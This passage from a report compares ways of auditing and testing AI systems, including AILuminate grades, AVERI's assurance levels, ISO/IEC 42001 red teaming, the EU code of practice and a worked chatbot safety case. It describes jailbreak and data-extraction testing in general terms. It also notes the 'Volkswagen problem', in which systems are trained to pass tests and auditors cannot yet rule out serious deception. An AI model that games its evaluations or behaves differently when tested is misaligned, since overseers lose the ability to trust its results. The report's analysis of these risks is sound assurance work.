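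Unlike AIUC-1, AILuminate has published thresholds. To be graded Excellent, a system must break the benchmark's rules in fewer than 0.1% of its answers, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The other grades depend on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference system made up of openly available models. A system is Good if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and Very Good if it is less than half. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, a chatbot at 1.2% is Good and one at 0.9% is Very Good. None of the first models MLCommons graded, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reached Excellent.

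The hidden prompts, public thresholds and outside tester give MLCommons a good basis for a scheme. An auditor would still have to confirm that the system MLCommons graded is the one on sale and decide which updates require a new grade. The main benchmark uses single, undisguised prompts, whereas a real attacker would disguise requests and keep trying. MLCommons released an early version of a separate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Neither benchmark tests whether an attacker could steal customer records that the chatbot can access, so the buyer would need another test for that.

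### Assurance levels for frontier audits

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new non-profit, proposed a way to grade audits of the companies that build the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whether or not they are favourable, so an AAL-2 finding that a model is dangerous deserves more confidence than an AAL-1 finding that it is safe.

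At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* calls "treaty-grade" assurance. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

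Like ISO/IEC 42001, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues examines an organisation and not just a model. They argue that harm can also come from weak security or from models that a company uses only internally, which a test of one public model can miss. But their auditors would have powers that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor lacks. These auditors could choose their own tests and measures, so one who thought the vendor's attacks were too easy could use harder ones. They could also get access to the model's internals, its training process and the company's staff.

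The proposal deals with updates more thoroughly than AIUC-1 does. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one no longer held. For the chatbot, a finding might read: "No tester extracted another customer's record from version 4.2. This finding holds only while the chatbot has no access to the refund system." It would lapse on the day the vendor connected that system, even if the next audit was ten months away. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, respond to new releases and serious incidents, and use software to watch for changes between reviews.

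The levels are a proposal, and AVERI does not intend to sell audits. Its director, Miles Brundage, told Fortune that existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, could sell them (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). AIUC is one of AVERI's funders, and two of the paper's many contributors work at AIUC, so the two projects are not fully independent.

### Red teaming inside an AI management system

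A vendor can also add attack tests to the management system it already has. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, suggest how to do this under ISO/IEC 42001. They work at Infosys, an IT services company, and use "red teaming" to mean simulated attacks that look for weaknesses. They divide the work among three parts of the standard:

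- Under operation (clause 8), the vendor defines what the team attacks, with which tools and procedures.
- Under performance evaluation (clause 9), it measures the results, audits the programme and reports to management.
- Under improvement (clause 10), it treats failures as nonconformities and corrects them.

Suppose the chatbot vendor sets a maximum success rate of 5% and its testers succeed in 120 of 2,000 attempts, or 6%. In an informal programme, the lead tester might mention this to a colleague and the release might go ahead. In the system that Srivastava and colleagues describe, the result would open a nonconformity, which someone would have to investigate and close. The certification auditor could later trace it from the first failed test to the retest. The programme would also be more likely to continue if the lead tester left.

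Srivastava and colleagues write that this can turn attack tests into "certification-grade evidence". That is true of claims 1 and 2, since the auditor could see that the vendor runs the tests and acts on the results. The tests also produce results for claim 3, but the vendor still runs the tests, sets the limit and decides who may see the results.

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has drafted a requirement that organisations carry out security assessments of their AI systems, such as red teaming, at least once a year. An outside assessor then examines the policies and the evidence, but does not have to carry out any attacks. The annual minimum is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets the vendor choose its own interval.

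### CEDAR-42001 and the Cruise crash

CEDAR-42001 is meant to help companies decide where they need technical tests. Surve and colleagues tried the method out on an invented fleet operator. It breaks clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor first records whether the organisation conforms, and later steps don't change that finding. The assessor then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on each of five points, such as whether anyone monitors it, and identifies the part of the system that the practice concerns. Software compares the result with the maturity that the risk requires and recommends an action.

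The second judgement is about the practices that auditors examined, so a practice can reach its target in a system that is not secure.

The method was applied to an October 2023 accident involving Cruise, a driverless taxi company. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. Investigators also criticised how the company reported the accident.

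Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of the 159 questions from public records. They recorded a nonconformity for 50 of them, including these two:

| | Communication (clause 7.4) | Operational control (clause 8.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Major nonconformity | Major nonconformity |
| Concern | Communication and disclosure | What the car did after a collision |
| Part of the system | Governance | Decision-making and control |
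| Traceability | 2 | 2 |
| Operation | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 1 |
| Improvement | 0 | 0 |
| Integration across the system | 0 | 1 |
| Kind of remedy | Controls on disclosure and review | Checks that the car stays still or fails safely |

An ordinary audit record would list two major nonconformities. The company can see from the additional columns that an engineer has to test the car's control software to address one, and a manager has to change how the company communicates to address the other.

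Cruise was not an ISO/IEC 42001-certified company in this exercise, and the 50 nonconformities do not show that an audit would have prevented the accident. Surve and colleagues worked from reports of a known failure, which naturally describe what went wrong and omit what worked. Other assessors might also have given different scores.

The method could still be useful to the chatbot vendor. Suppose its auditors find that the procedure for controlling access to customer records conforms to the standard, but that nobody checks whether the controls work. CEDAR-42001 would keep the finding of conformity and recommend stronger assurance, which might mean attacking the database. The vendor would then have to run that attack to learn whether one customer could obtain another's record.

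### Legal duties in the EU and Illinois

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can meet the AI Act's requirements on evaluation and adversarial testing. Signing is voluntary. A signatory writes a safety framework that includes the levels of risk it will accept, then evaluates each model against it. Under the code, testers should match the skill of realistic attackers and check whether someone could get around the safeguards.

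Signatories therefore have to test the model itself, and independent outside evaluators must normally test it too. The code makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office and must update it when new facts undermine its conclusions. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary.

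The code combines a process with evidence about behaviour, but the developer still sets the level of acceptable risk. The harms it deals with are very large, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The chatbot's buyer might learn something about the underlying model from a published summary, but nothing about the vendor's customer records.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It resembles laws in California and New York that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The audit applies to the developer, so the auditor will probably mainly check whether the company followed its own framework. The audit requirement does not in itself oblige the auditor to test a model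 by attacking it.

How much such an audit reveals about behaviour would depend on what the developer promises in the framework. If the developer promised "appropriate testing" before each release, an auditor could do little more than confirm that some testing took place. If the framework contained a numerical limit, like the two that xAI publishes, the auditor could check whether the developer ran the test and whether the model met the limit.

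Auditors who mainly check a developer's work can also run some tests. The Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by leading AI companies, distinguishes between confirming a developer's assessment and applying independent methods. Confirmation can include repeating the developer's tests, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution measurements. Repeating the tests would expose false or careless results, but it would not cover attacks the developer never thought of.

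### A safety case for the chatbot

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The National Research Council recommended a similar document, called a dependability case. Such a document is a practical way to combine an audit with a test, because its author has to explain what each piece of evidence contributes.

Suppose the vendor wants to support the example of claim 4: someone with an ordinary customer account and a week to spend has less than a 1% chance of extracting another customer's record from version 4.2. Its safety case might run as follows:

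1. Outside testers made 300,000 independent attempts on version 4.2, and none succeeded. With 95% confidence, the success rate is below 0.001%.
2. The chatbot accepts no more than 1,000 messages a week from one account. At the highest rate consistent with the test, 1,000 attempts have just under a 1% chance of success.
3. The vendor's server logs contain all 300,000 attempts, so the testers did the work they reported.
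4. Checksums and configuration records show that the version on sale is the one the testers attacked.
5. The argument assumes that attackers are no more skilled than the testers and use only one account.

The first step is a behavioural test. An auditor can supply most of the evidence for the next three by examining settings, logs and change records. Without that evidence, the test would not support the claim. Suppose the auditor finds that staff switched off the message limit during a busy month. An attacker who sent 10,000 messages in a week could have had up to a 9.5% chance of success, even though the test result had not changed.

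The fifth step is the weakest, because an attacker might open ten accounts or read about a new jailbreak that the testers did not know. By stating the assumption, the vendor lets the buyer ask specific questions, such as whether the vendor detects people with several accounts and how soon it repeats the test after someone publishes a new attack.

### The schemes' answers to objections

The schemes that involve tests differ in most of the details that matter to a buyer:

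| Scheme | Who tests | What they test, and when | Pass mark | What outsiders see | What ends the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | The agent in production, every quarter | No published success rate | The certificate, and test details if the vendor shares them | The end of 12 months, and possibly a failed test |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | The version submitted | Published thresholds for five grades | The grade | A change of version |
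| AVERI's proposal | Independent auditors | Systems and the company, periodically and after major changes | The company's policies, the law and good practice | A summary or redacted report | The failure of a stated condition |
| Red teaming under ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor | Whatever its procedure specifies | The vendor's own limit | The certificate | Whatever its procedure specifies |
| EU code of practice | The developer and usually outside evaluators | The model, before release and afterwards | The developer's own risk limits | Possibly a summary | New facts that undermine the report |

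Cost is the most common practical objection to repeated tests. AIUC-1 has no list price. Companies have to pay for an audit, quarterly tests and repairs, and Mindgard considers it realistic mainly for large businesses. Red teaming under ISO/IEC 42001 is probably the cheapest option, because a certified company can reuse its existing internal audits and management reviews. AILuminate spreads the cost of writing prompts over every system that MLCommons grades. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, and would reserve the more demanding levels for the companies closest to the state of the art.

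Developers worry that outsiders will learn their secrets or help attackers. Under AVERI's proposal, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter one. Under the EU code, the AI Office similarly receives more information than the public does.

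Vendors may also train their products specifically to pass the tests. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret and publishes a separate set for practice. AIUC-1 uses a library of more than 5,000 attack scenarios, which AIUC expands every quarter. The expansion helps only if AIUC reports results on the new scenarios separately. If a chatbot trained to resist all 5,000 old scenarios fails 50 of 500 new ones, its overall failure rate is 0.9%, but its failure rate on the new scenarios is 10%. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and protect those measures from gaming, but they concede that nobody can yet run an audit that rules out serious deception.

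The objection about money is most serious for AIUC-1. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also helps vendors fix their gaps before it tests their agents, while ISO/IEC 42006 bars certification bodies from giving their clients such advice. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money on the agents it insures if it certified them too leniently.

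That reply is partly convincing, since neither the auditors in Gujarat nor the certifiers of management systems lose money when a client turns out to be unsafe. But Mindgard reports that a licensed insurer issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on losses. If a certified agent caused a $1 million claim, the insurer would pay it and AIUC might lose some commission. AIUC would lose nothing if a certified vendor had bought no insurance, or if a leak never led to a claim.

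Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. MLCommons does not depend on a single vendor, but its members include companies whose models it grades. None of these schemes has yet adopted the central payment and random assignment of auditors that worked in Gujarat.
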